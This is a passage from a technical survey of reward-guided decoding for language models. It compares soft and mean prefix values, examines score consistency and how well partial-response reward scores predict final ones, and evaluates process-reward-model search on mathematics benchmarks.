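3. That sum is the base model's average of exp(β · r(s + c)), which by definition equals exp(β · V(s)). So π*(s) = π_base(s) · exp(β · V(s)) / Z.
4. The probability of the next token v is π*(s + v) divided by π*(s), which gives

π*(v | s) = π_base(v | s) · exp(β · V(s + v)) / exp(β · V(s)).

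The denominator is the same for every candidate v, so dropping it leaves the ARGS rule with the soft value in place of the raw score. Sampling every token by this rule produces exactly the target distribution. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) prove this result for a more general class of targets in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive it from reinforcement learning in *Q♯* and credit earlier work going back to 2018. By 2026 it was a routine step in proofs, for instance in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026).

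The derivation determines what a prefix score must be for guidance to hit this target, except that the same constant can be added to the scores of all candidates for the next token. That constant can differ between prefixes, so the adjusted scores still work for choosing the next token but can mislead a beam search, which compares different prefixes. The derivation doesn't make anything easier to compute, since exp(β · V) for the empty prefix is Z itself.

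Step 3 also shows how to estimate the soft value by sampling rollouts from the base model, scoring them when they are finished, and averaging exp(β · r). The estimate is unreliable with few rollouts, because rare good endings dominate the average. Zhou and colleagues describe a choice between a safe branch, which always gives a reward of 0.1, and a risky one, which gives 1 with probability 5% and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.05. As β grows, guidance by the mean settles on the safe branch and gets 0.1, while guidance by the soft value settles on the risky branch and gets 1, because later steps steer to the good ending. The soft value of the risky branch exceeds 0.1 once β passes about 1.4, and at β = 10 it is 0.70. But ten rollouts from that branch miss the good ending 60% of the time, and its soft value is then estimated as 0.

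Small errors in the scores can also add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which a response is any string of the letters a, b and c, and succeeds if it contains no c. Suppose the learned score is right except that exp(β · V) is 10% too high after every a. Guidance then picks a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The difference is too small to notice in one token, but over 1,000 tokens it produces 524 a's on average instead of 500, and chance alone would usually keep the count within about 16 of 500.

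In another of their examples, each score is correct for the prefix without its newest token. All candidates then get the same score and guidance disappears, although exp(β · V) is never wrong by more than a factor of two. A score can therefore be accurate on average but useless for choosing between candidates, if its errors hide the differences between them. Rohatgi and colleagues do find one harmless kind of error, where the scores are the exact soft values of a slightly different reward and the mistakes don't accumulate with length.

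### Two prefixes compared

The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues gives an example in which the definitions conflict. Some subscripts in the printed proof are mixed up, but the intended case is easy to reconstruct. After prefix A, the base model writes an ending worth +6 or −6, each with probability one half. After prefix B, it always writes an ending worth 4. The soft value of A is (1/β) log((exp(6β) + exp(−6β)) / 2), and the soft value of B is 4 for every β.

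| Value | Prefix A | Prefix B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 4 | B |
| Maximum | 6 | 4 | A |
| Minimum | −6 | 4 | B |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 5.31 | 4 | A |
| Soft value, β = 0.1 | 1.70 | 4 | B |

Rashid and colleagues use the example to argue against the mean, which ranks A below B even though only A leads to the best response. The soft value's ranking of A and B reverses at a β of about 0.34.

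Zhou and colleagues give an equivalent definition of the soft value: the highest value that steering from this prefix can achieve for expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. At β = 1, guidance reaches the +6 ending almost every time, up from half the time under the base model. The expected reward is 6.00 and the penalty is 0.69, which gives 5.31. At β = 0.1, guidance reaches +6 only 77% of the time, so the expected reward is 3.22 and the penalty is 1.52, which gives 1.70.

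Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin with A or B. Unguided responses then average 2.0 and end at −6 a quarter of the time. At β = 1, responses drawn from the exact target begin with A 79% of the time, average 5.6, and end at −6 about five times in a million. Responses guided by the mean almost always begin with B and average about 4.0. At β = 0.1, 44% of responses from the exact target begin with A, and 10% of all responses from that target end at −6.

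So the mean and the soft value rest on different assumptions about what happens after the prefix. The mean assumes the −6 ending has an even chance of occurring. The soft value at β = 1 gives that ending little weight because it assumes guidance will steer away from it. Whether that assumption holds depends on the later scores. If the reward model can't tell the two endings apart until they are written, the chance is even again, and B was the better choice.

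Preference frequency also favours B, but only slightly. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer a response that begins with A to one that begins with B 44% of the time. The response that begins with A scores either two points higher or far lower, and how much lower has little effect on that percentage.

A third prefix, C, which always ends at 0, shows a problem with this definition. Responses from A beat responses from C exactly half the time, so A and C need equal scores. Responses from B beat those from C 98% of the time, so B should also beat A 98% of the time, but the actual figure is 56%. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, even with a more flexible model or more data. The result Rashid and colleagues proved in 2024 therefore holds only when some set of scores fits all the comparisons. Otherwise, training finds a compromise between them.

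The conflict is milder when the reward has only two levels, such as 1 for a correct math answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the probability that the base model finishes correctly, the mean is p and the soft value is (1/β) log(1 + p · (exp(β) − 1)). Both increase with p, so they rank all prefixes in the same order.

The soft value and the mean still differ in how strongly they steer decoding. At β = 10, guidance by the soft value favours a prefix with a 90% success rate over one with a 20% rate by a factor of 4.5, while guidance by the mean favours it by a factor of about 1,100. The soft value has the stronger effect when one prefix has a 10% chance of success and the other has none, favouring the better one by a factor of about 2,200, compared with only 2.7 for the mean. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found that guidance by the mean moved their models more than twice as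 far from the base model and gave slightly lower accuracy, although the two scorers also differed in how they were trained.

### Should the value depend on the base model?

In the 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues conclude from the +6 and −6 example that the value of a prefix should depend only on the reward model, never on the base model. Guidance is supposed to improve the base model, so in their view it makes no sense to guide it with a value that depends on what it already tends to generate.

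The objection is partly right about the mean, which is lower for A because of a mistake that guidance could prevent. But the procedure isn't circular. It estimates how well the current model would do from each point and departs from that model where another choice looks better, which is a standard way to improve a decision rule. With exact mean values, each guided step raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged, so on average the result can't be worse than the base model. In the example, the expected reward rises from 2.0 to 4.0, though this is still below the target's 5.6.

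For the reward-weighted target, the score must depend on the base model, because π_base is part of the target. Suppose the base model reaches the +6 ending after prefix A only once in 1,000 attempts, and everything else stays the same. The maximum reward after A is still 6, but the soft value at β = 1 drops from 5.31 to −0.90, and fewer than 1% of responses drawn from the target now begin with A. A score that doesn't depend on the base model would stay the same after this change, so it can't be right in both cases.

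Even for somebody who only wants the highest reward, the maximum is a good target only if the search can find the best ending, and real decoders try only a handful of options. A procedure that samples eight segments at the decisive point has a 0.8% chance of drawing the one that leads to +6, and a token-level method that keeps the ten most probable tokens may exclude it. A decoder that uses the maximum gives A a value of 6, enters it, and then almost certainly ends at −6. The decoder that Rashid and colleagues propose also adds the base model's log-probability to each score, as ARGS does, so the base model strongly influences how the response ends.

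The maximum is also the value most exposed to reward hacking, because the reward model may well overrate whichever possible ending it scores highest.

The practical case for independence is better. A value that doesn't involve the base model can guide any model, whereas Rashid and colleagues note that a value learned from one model's rollouts needs retraining for another. Even this disadvantage may be small, since Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer also improved a base model it had not been trained for. On the whole, the claim holds for an exhaustive search for the highest reward but not for guided decoding as people practise it, where the value of a prefix has to reflect what the decoder will do next.

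### Score consistency

A different approach is to leave the exact values open and only require that the scores of prefixes and finished responses agree in their order. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, call this score consistency. A reward model has it if, for any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt and any length t,

r(y) ≥ r(y′) implies r(first t tokens of y) ≥ r(first t tokens of y′).

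They pad the shorter response if the lengths differ. A better response must never have been behind, at any point along the way.

Their theorem states that a score-consistent reward model can guide a language model to the response with the highest reward, whether the procedure chooses tokens, blocks or sentences. This holds because the best response scores at least as high as every other, so by consistency each of its prefixes scores at least as high as every other prefix of the same length. A procedure that always keeps the top-scoring candidate therefore builds the best response piece by piece. The proof assumes that the right piece is always among the candidates and that there is a single top scorer, since "at least as high" allows ties.

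Consistency usually forces prefixes to tie. In the example, A can end at +6 and B ends at 4, so consistency requires r(A) ≥ r(B). But A can also end at −6, so it requires r(B) ≥ r(A) as well. The two scores must be equal, and the reward model provides no basis for choosing between A and B. In general, one prefix can score strictly higher than another of the same length only if every possible ending of the first beats every ending of the second.

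One tie can also force others. Prefix C always ends at 0, which lies between A's two endings, so C must tie with A too. B and C then have equal scores, although every response from B is four points better than every response from C. In real text, nearly every opening can lead to both excellent and terrible responses, and a single such opening forces a tie with every prefix of the same length whose endings fall between its own. A fully consistent reward model could therefore barely distinguish between early prefixes.

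In the extreme case of the arbitrariness theorem, the model scores every prefix zero. For responses of equal length, this model is fully score-consistent, because the prefix of a better response never scores below that of a worse one. But it provides no guidance before the last token, so decoding finds the best response only if every tie happens to be broken in its favor.

In the example, the mean, the maximum and the soft value all violate score consistency because each ranks one of A and B above the other. A weaker condition is enough for finding the best response. Its prefixes must score at least as high as all others, and any prefix that ties with them must also have a continuation that is an equally good response. The maximum meets this condition, which allows it to rank B above C.

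Xie and colleagues caution that a model that is consistent in this sense may still favour openings that people would judge to be worse, so they also require the scores of prefixes to agree with human preferences about those prefixes. They present strict consistency as the ideal, but their training loss compares truncated pairs in the same way as the 2024 method of Rashid and colleagues. Such a loss trains the model to give higher scores to prefixes whose responses win more often in the data, which allows for overlapping outcomes and doesn't force the ties.

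## How well do scores of unfinished responses predict scores of finished ones?

Published measurements vary widely. Xie and colleagues compared the first 5 tokens of better and worse responses, and reward models scored the better response's prefix higher only 57% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Quamar and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.97 between the scores of prefixes and finished responses. Both results can be right because the tests compare different texts and define success differently. Neither test covers the choice a decoder makes, which is between several continuations of the same prefix.

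### Accuracy on pairs of responses

Xie and colleagues cut both responses in each HH-RLHF pair to the same number of tokens and counted how often the reward model scored the preferred response's prefix higher. The rate rose from 57% at 5 tokens to only 60% at 50. Their experiments used five reward models with up to 13 billion parameters. They don't report the number of pairs. They take the result as evidence that reward models lack score consistency, which would require the better response to score at least as high as the other at every length.

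GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also stood in for human judges and chose the better of two prefixes. The reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length. But the judges chose the text that read better so far, so this agreement doesn't show that the reward models or the judges could predict the ending. The judges picked the preferred response's prefix less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50.

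A rate below 50% may result from how the paper counts ties, rather than from reward models doing worse than guessing. Two responses that open with the same five tokens get equal scores. The paper counts such a pair as a failure when measuring how often reward models prefer the better response, but as a success when measuring agreement if the reward model and the judge both call it a tie. If a tenth of the pairs opened identically, excluding them would raise the reward models' 57% to 63% and lower an agreement rate of 65% to 61%. The two rates may therefore hardly differ at 5 tokens. Identical prefixes should be rare by 50 tokens.

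The gap between the two scores grows with length. UltraRM-13B reached 63% of its largest gap after 15 tokens, while the much smaller DeBERTa model took 35 tokens to reach about the same percentage. A larger gap makes guidance stronger, because β multiplies it, but doesn't necessarily make the preference correct more often. Accuracy improved by only three points between 5 and 50 tokens.

Newer reward models don't do better by default. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and tested them on the first half of each response in a pair. The main dataset was Skywork, which has about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held out for testing. The last column below is for models that also learned to predict the final score from every prefix.

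| Data | Reward model | Finished responses | First halves | First halves, after training on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.6% | 76.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 53.3% | 66.1% |

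The standard models' scores also fluctuate from token to token. For the Llama model on Skywork, scores typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next and differed from the final score by 3.7 points (both root mean squares). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 3-point lead means a 95% chance of being preferred, so cutting a candidate one token earlier or later could change which candidate scores highest.

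On HH-RLHF, Nikulkov's 53% at the halfway point is lower than the 60% that Xie and colleagues found at 50 tokens. One possible reason is that Nikulkov took the reward model's output at the middle token, but standard training uses only the output at the end-of-text token. A decoder can add that token to each prefix before scoring it, which may give better results. The two studies also used different reward models, and Nikulkov compared halves of responses, which differ in length whenever the full responses do.

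### Correlation with the final score

Using a LLaMA-7B reward model and HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues compared cuts at fixed lengths with cuts where the base model is uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new phrase or idea begins. At these semantic boundaries, the reward model was nearly as accurate as on finished responses, and its scores correlated clearly better with the final reward than they did at fixed-length cuts. A second test, with a Llama-2-7B reward model on UltraFeedback, gave the same ordering. The paper plots these results without stating the values, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other studies. An improvement is plausible because scores jump between neighbouring tokens, so a cut in the middle of a phrase may catch the score at an arbitrary point.

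Li and colleagues also argue that, at semantic boundaries, the reward model approximates the mean value of the prefix under the base model. One of their own findings counts against this. If the base model writes the text, the exact mean values of prefixes, averaged over many responses, must equal the average final reward, whether they are taken after 10 tokens or after 50. Yet they found that longer prefixes score higher on average, so they raise their acceptance threshold with length. An offset that depends only on length doesn't affect comparisons between candidates of equal length, but it favours the longer segment when lengths differ.

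Quamar and colleagues scored responses of up to 128 tokens after each fixed block of 32 tokens. They used 50 random HH-RLHF prompts, Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, and the preference-trained DeBERTa reward model from their harmlessness tests, which has 0.3 billion parameters. The Pearson correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. The early Pearson figure is imprecise, because with 50 independent responses its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.69.

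*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation between partial and final scores for responses to a single prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to a request for help with stealing from a bank account, and a Mistral-7B reward model scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. The best response, which began with a firm refusal, scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end. Another, which began by describing how hackers usually work, went from −1.88 to −0.50.

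If Sun and colleagues had stopped every response that scored below 2.92 at the first check, they would have kept the best one and saved about 85.5% of the tokens, though nobody knows the right threshold in advance. Early rejection is an easier task than guided decoding because a 256-token prefix is long and the best response only has to avoid rejection. Blockwise search keeps only the top candidate, so it discards a good opening that ranks second.

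*TreeBoN* (2024) disputes the assumption behind early rejection, that low partial scores predict low final scores. It tracks the scores of two responses sentence by sentence, using Llama3-8B and a reward model from the same family, and calls the partial scores "chaotic and not accurate". A response with a low score partway through could still end with a high one. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and it could happen often even if partial and final scores are positively correlated.

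### Putting the results on one scale

Kendall's τ equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.42 therefore means that 71% of pairs are in the right order.

| Study | Prefix | Standard of correctness | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov, HH-RLHF | first half | human preference | 53% |
| Xie and colleagues | 50 tokens | human preference | 60% |
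| Quamar and colleagues | 32 tokens | the reward model's own final score | 71% |
| Quamar and colleagues | 96 tokens | the reward model's own final score | 92% |

The standard of correctness accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a reward model puts two prefixes in the same order as its own final scores 71% of the time, and its final scores agree with human preferences 72% of the time, as Nikulkov's model did on HH-RLHF. If the errors are independent, the prefix scores agree with people when both steps are right or both are wrong:

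0.71 × 0.72 + 0.29 × 0.28 = 0.59.

So one model could score 71% on one test and 59% on the other. The figures come from different models, and the match with Xie and colleagues' 60% may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that the two results are compatible.

### Why correlation rises as the response gets longer

A prefix is part of the finished response, so their scores tend to correlate even if the reward model cannot predict the rest of the response. Suppose a response has four blocks whose contributions to the reward are independent and have the same variance, and a prefix's score is the sum of its blocks' contributions. The correlation between the score after k blocks and the final reward is then √(k/4).

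| Blocks written | Correlation across separate responses | Correlation among candidates that differ only from the newest block on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The correlation across separate responses rises to 0.87 even though the score contains no information about the fourth block. After one block, no score could do better than 0.50 here, because the later blocks are unpredictable. A correlation near 0.5 early on may therefore be as high as possible, and a much higher one later does not necessarily mean that the score predicts the unwritten part of the response.

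The correlation is lower among candidates at one step than across separate responses because the candidates share all the earlier blocks, which add the same amount to each score. This matters when the reward model scores the newest block inaccurately. In the extreme case, the score doesn't depend on that block at all, as in one of the examples by Rohatgi and colleagues. After three blocks, the correlation across separate responses would still be 0.71, but the decoder would be choosing among the candidates at random.

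Quamar and colleagues provide some evidence that candidates become harder to tell apart. On the same 50 prompts, the variance in scores among samples for the same prompt fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% from the first to the fourth. They infer that the base model is less certain about its first tokens than about later ones. Another likely reason is that candidates for a later block share most of their text. The gaps that Xie and colleagues measured grew with length because their pairs were separate responses, which can diverge further with every token.

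Responses that end early may also have raised the figure of 0.97. If a response stops within 96 tokens, its text after three blocks is already the finished response, so the two scores are identical. Quamar and colleagues don't mention excluding such responses.

### How differences between prompts inflate correlation

Some prompts get high scores whatever the response, and others get low ones. Sun and colleagues observe that reward distributions vary substantially between prompts. Pooling many prompts raises the correlation between partial and final scores, because these differences appear in both.

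Let B be the variance between prompts, W the variance among responses to one prompt, and ρ the correlation within a prompt. If partial and final scores have the same variances and the effect of each prompt is the same on both, the pooled correlation is

(B + ρW) / (B + W).

With B = 9 and W = 1, the pooled correlation is 0.9 even when ρ is zero, meaning partial scores carry no information about which response to a given prompt is better. The usual reward model training doesn't determine how scores differ between prompts, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

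Quamar and colleagues don't say whether they computed their correlations within each prompt or across all 50. Sun and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing 1,000 responses to one prompt. But those responses could differ from the first word, and for a harmful request the opening often determines whether the response refuses. Once a decoder has chosen an opening, all its remaining candidates share it.

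This invented example shows how misleading a pooled correlation can be. For each of three prompts, a decoder has three candidates for the next segment. The first number in each cell is the candidate's current score, and the second is the average reward of the finished responses it leads to.

| Prompt | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 6.8 → 6.9 | 6.4 → 7.6 | 5.9 → 7.8 |
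| A tax question | 2.1 → 1.5 | 1.7 → 2.4 | 1.2 → 2.9 |
| A request for medical advice | −2.9 → −3.6 | −3.3 → −2.7 | −3.8 → −2.2 |

Across all nine candidates, the Pearson correlation between the scores of unfinished and finished responses is 0.98. But the decoder picks candidate 1 every time, which is always the worst choice. The average final reward is 1.60, compared with 2.29 for choosing at random and 2.83 for always choosing the best candidate.

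### How accurate could a prefix score be?

No prefix score can reach 100% accuracy, so 60% is better than it looks. One limit is the reward model's accuracy on finished responses, since the model is unlikely to judge the first half of a response more reliably than the whole. People disagree about many HH-RLHF pairs, and Nikulkov's standard model matched the recorded preference in only 72.2% of the dataset's pairs.

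Uncertainty about the unwritten text further limits how often a scorer can agree with human preferences. Suppose this uncertainty means that even an ideal scorer is right only 80% of the time when predicting which of two responses the reward model will prefer once they are finished. By the same calculation as before, it would agree with human preferences on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. A standard reward model at 60% would then be close to the limit.

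Models trained on prefixes give a rough idea of what is possible in practice. Nikulkov's prefix-trained model reached 66.1% on the first halves of HH-RLHF responses. The largest model that Xie and colleagues trained on prefixes reached 64.7% at 50 tokens, and their stand-in judges stayed below 65% at that length. These results suggest a practical limit in the mid-60s on this dataset, although a better method might raise it. Nikulkov's standard model scored 3.3 points above 50% on HH-RLHF, about a fifth of the prefix-trained model's 16.1-point gain. On UltraFeedback, its gain was about a tenth of the prefix-trained model's.

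The limit depends strongly on the pairs being compared. On Skywork, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.9% accuracy on first halves after prefix training, which shows that the openings of those responses contain much information that standard training leaves unused. But Skywork pairs are also easier, since standard models judge more than 90% of the finished pairs correctly. Some of what the models learn may also be specific to the dataset. A model trained to score prefixes on HH-RLHF was right on 66.5% of the Skywork first halves, compared with 84.6% for a model trained on Skywork itself. Candidates that one language model samples after the same prefix are probably more alike than the paired responses in either dataset, so their limit is likely lower.

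### A test of the decoder's actual choice

None of these studies reports how often a reward model chooses well among candidates that share a prefix. Anyone planning to use guided decoding can measure this directly on a sample of prompts:

1. Run the guided decoder and save the prefixes it reaches at several points in the response.
2. At each point, record the scores of the candidates it would choose between.
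3. Finish every candidate several times under the procedure that will write the rest in practice, and average the final rewards.
4. Compare the candidate with the highest score with the average candidate and with the best one.

The result fits into one number:

selection gain = (R_top − R_average) / (R_best − R_average),

where R_top is the average final reward after the top-scoring candidate, R_average the average over all candidates, and R_best the average after the candidate that turned out best. Each is an average over all the saved choices. A gain of 1 means the scores always find the best candidate, 0 means they do no better than chance, and a negative number means they do harm. The bread, tax and medical example has a selection gain of about −1.3.

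The share of candidate pairs ranked correctly is a useful second measure, but it weights a near-tie the same as a choice between a helpful response and a dangerous one. Both measures should be calculated separately for early and late positions, because a good average can hide poor choices in the first block, where the candidates differ most.

Too few rollouts make the best candidate look better than it is. If eight candidates are equally good and the final reward has a standard deviation of 2, then with four rollouts each, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 1.4 points better than the average. Using half the rollouts to identify the best candidate and the other half to estimate its reward avoids this. A test with 100 prompts, three positions, eight candidates and eight rollouts needs 19,200 completions, which is a lot for one answer but manageable as a one-off check.

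This test uses the same reward model to score partial and finished responses, so it can't detect responses that the model overrates throughout. Having people or a different model judge a sample of the finished responses would help separate that error from the error of scoring too early.

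## Do step-by-step verifiers for mathematics fail in the same way?

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of early scoring because a computer can check the final answer against the known one, so a wrong solution counts as wrong even if the reward model scores it highly. Process reward models, often called verifiers, also suit early scoring better because they are trained on the individual steps of solutions. Even so, they have much the same weaknesses as conversational reward models. Guided search usually beats a single unguided attempt, but it doesn't reliably beat best-of-N.

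### Guided search compared with best-of-N

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested several search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions, and a process reward model of the same size and family scored them.

| Method | What the verifier scores | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
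| Best-of-8 | finished solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search with four prefixes | every step | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 next steps, one prefix | every step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 next steps, one prefix | every step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | the ends of rollouts | 71.2% |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | nothing | 71.4% |

The gaps are small, and for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search they could be due to chance. But the search methods generated considerably more tokens than best-of-8 without doing better. Choosing each next step greedily was significantly worse than best-of-8, and more candidates per step didn't help. On average, at least one of the base model's eight solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, so the base model wasn't the limiting factor.

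Cinquin and colleagues also correlated the score of each step with the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline at earlier steps is unavoidable, but 0.5 is low for a solution that is almost complete. Correlations were higher on GSM8K and MATH, the two problem sets used to train the verifier, than on the other problem sets.

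### Long reasoning and step quality

Recent reasoning models write much longer solutions, with false starts, checks and corrections. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that for these models, beam search with a process reward model doesn't consistently outperform methods without one. They attribute this to "step quality degradation", in which the expected quality of a step either rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls from the start. Beyond the peak, a search that keeps extending its prefixes chooses among increasingly poor steps.

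Their remedy stops the search at the peak, which it detects from z-scores of nearby rewards. A z-score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. If recent steps averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a step with a reward of 0.65 would have a z-score of −3. With a standard deviation of 0.20, its z-score would be only −0.75, which is within ordinary fluctuation. The rule can therefore adapt to problems where rewards vary more. Zhang and colleagues report that this method beat standard guided beam search and methods without a verifier across several benchmarks and model sizes.

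A fall in rewards doesn't have to mean a fall in quality, though, because verifiers can be biased against late steps. *LUCID* (2026) compared the share of reasoning steps that GPT-5-mini rated correct with the share that were correct. The largest error was for restatements in the last fifth of a solution, where GPT-5-mini's figure was 43.9 percentage points too low. GPT-5-mini is a general language model, so the size of the bias may differ for trained process reward models. There is also evidence that quality sometimes does fall. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cut reasoning off at random points and found that correctness doesn't rise steadily, so a correct early answer can become wrong with further reasoning.

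Guided search can still work on long reasoning. *Value-Guided Search* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to select blocks of text during generation. With this guidance and a budget of 64 generations, a DeepSeek model of the same size averaged 45.7% on four sets of competition problems. The method made better use of extra computation than majority voting or best-of-N. It chose the final answer by a weighted majority vote over the finished solutions, so it didn't depend on a single partial solution being kept at every selection step.

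### Rejecting half-written steps

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, apply a process reward model even earlier, in the middle of a step:

1. The base model writes the first τ tokens of the next step for each of N candidates.
2. The verifier scores these fragments, and the search keeps the best N/M.
3. The base model completes the surviving steps, and the search extends each in M ways, which restores the total to N.

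The correlation between the scores of partial and completed steps was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Halfway through a step, partial scores explained 63% of the variance in the completed steps' scores with one verifier and 72% with another (correlations of 0.79 and 0.85). These figures measure how well a fragment predicts the verifier's own score at the end of one step, not how well it predicts the final answer.

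Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without loss of accuracy. Their detailed results are less uniform. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 with a verifier of 7 billion parameters:

| Base model | Candidates | No early rejection | After 32 tokens | After 64 | After 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 46.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
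| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 51.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.1% |

Rejection after 32 tokens lowered scores by 3 to 7 points in every row. After 128 tokens, Llama's score barely fell and Qwen's rose. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that Qwen benefits because it writes long, exploratory solutions, and dropping weak ones early makes room for new attempts. In the last row, computation fell by a factor of 2.7.

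They also offer a guarantee. It assumes that a step's final score is an increasing function of its partial score plus independent noise, and that the expected partial scores put the candidates in the same order as the expected final scores. Let Δ be the smallest expected lead of the best candidate over any other, and σ the size of the noise. Then

probability of rejecting the best candidate ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²).

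With 64 candidates, the right-hand side drops below 1 only when Δ exceeds about 4σ, so the bound is uninformative unless the best candidate is far ahead. The second assumption also rules out the main danger, which is that a good solution looks worse than the others at first. The paper describes the risk as falling exponentially with the length of the fragment, but τ doesn't appear in the formula. That would be true if every token added the same expected lead, because the lead would then grow in proportion to τ while the noise grew only in proportion to √τ.

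### The square-root model and a decisive late step

As a benchmark for such correlations, Cheshmi and colleagues use the same model as the earlier four-block example, with tokens in place of blocks. Each of L tokens adds an independent amount with variance s² to the final score F, and the partial score P covers the first τ. The unwritten tokens are independent of P, so the covariance of P and F is just the variance of P:

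Cov(P, F) = Var(P) = τs², and Var(F) = Ls².

The correlation is therefore

τs² / √(τs² · Ls²) = √(τ/L).

This gives a correlation of about 0.71 halfway through, and a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the text. Cheshmi and colleagues measured somewhat higher correlations halfway through a step, 0.79 and 0.85. Steps that had already ended by 64 tokens may have raised their figure for that length.

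In the model, every token matters equally. If instead 100 ordinary tokens, each with a standard deviation of 1, precede one decisive step that adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability, the variance of the final score rises from 100 to 500.

| Text written | Correlation without the decisive step | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.45 |
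| 100 tokens and the decisive step | – | 1.00 |

When a sign error in the last line of a proof or calculation makes an otherwise correct solution wrong, the score becomes informative only after almost the whole text is written. The correlation between early and final scores can even be negative if the choices that raise the early score also make a bad final step more likely, as when a chess player's queen takes a defended pawn and is then captured. Cheshmi and colleagues warn that early rejection may discard the best candidate in tasks with delayed rewards, such as creative writing or code that has to backtrack.

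### Length bias in step scores

Some scorers favour longer solution steps. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) replaces the trained verifier with a large language model and scores each step by its average log-probability per token. On three sets of mathematics problems, longer steps received higher scores despite the averaging. This is probably because the first few tokens of a step, which determine what to do next, are hard to predict, while the rest are easier. For example, if the first token has a log-probability of −2 and every later one −0.2, a 5-token step averages −0.56 and a 20-token step −0.29, so the longer step scores higher even if it is no better.

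Chegini and Feizi avoid the problem by cutting candidates into chunks of equal length, typically 20 or 50 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the candidates, and Qwen2.5-32B scored them. Their better method subtracts the small model's average log-probability from the large model's score, which favours text that is more probable under the large model than under the small one. With 32 candidates per chunk, this method reached 69.6% on MATH and 39.0% on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems. Search with a 72-billion-parameter process reward model reached 69.8% on MATH and 32.4% on Minerva Math.

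Chegini and Feizi's evidence for the bias comes from single solutions to many different problems. It doesn't directly compare candidates for the same next step, so it doesn't show how often length would change the choice. The bias may also explain another of their results. When they used the large model's likelihood to select among finished solutions, accuracy on MATH fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of solutions grew, while the same kind of score worked well on chunks. They attribute the drop to timing, since selecting among finished solutions comes too late to prevent an error, but finished solutions also vary in length, whereas chunks don't.

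Other scorers have the opposite bias. In *LUCID*, GPT-5-mini rated long steps too low, partly because they tend to come late in a solution. Giving candidates equal lengths would remove this difference between them too, but cutting at a fixed length often leaves a sentence unfinished.

### Correct steps that score badly

A verifier that underrates a correct step can cause a search to abandon a solution that would have succeeded. *LUCID* found that errors were concentrated in certain kinds of steps. GPT-5-mini rated computations 14.6 points too low and verification steps 11.9 points too low. A search that relied on these ratings could reject a solution because it included a step to check earlier work.

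Likelihood scores can also penalize unusual solutions. If most solutions to a geometry problem begin with a diagram and one begins with complex numbers, the complex-number opening may have a low probability even if it leads to a shorter proof. A verifier that treats every step after the first mistake as wrong will likewise give low scores to a solution that finds and repairs the mistake.

### More candidates, more errors to exploit

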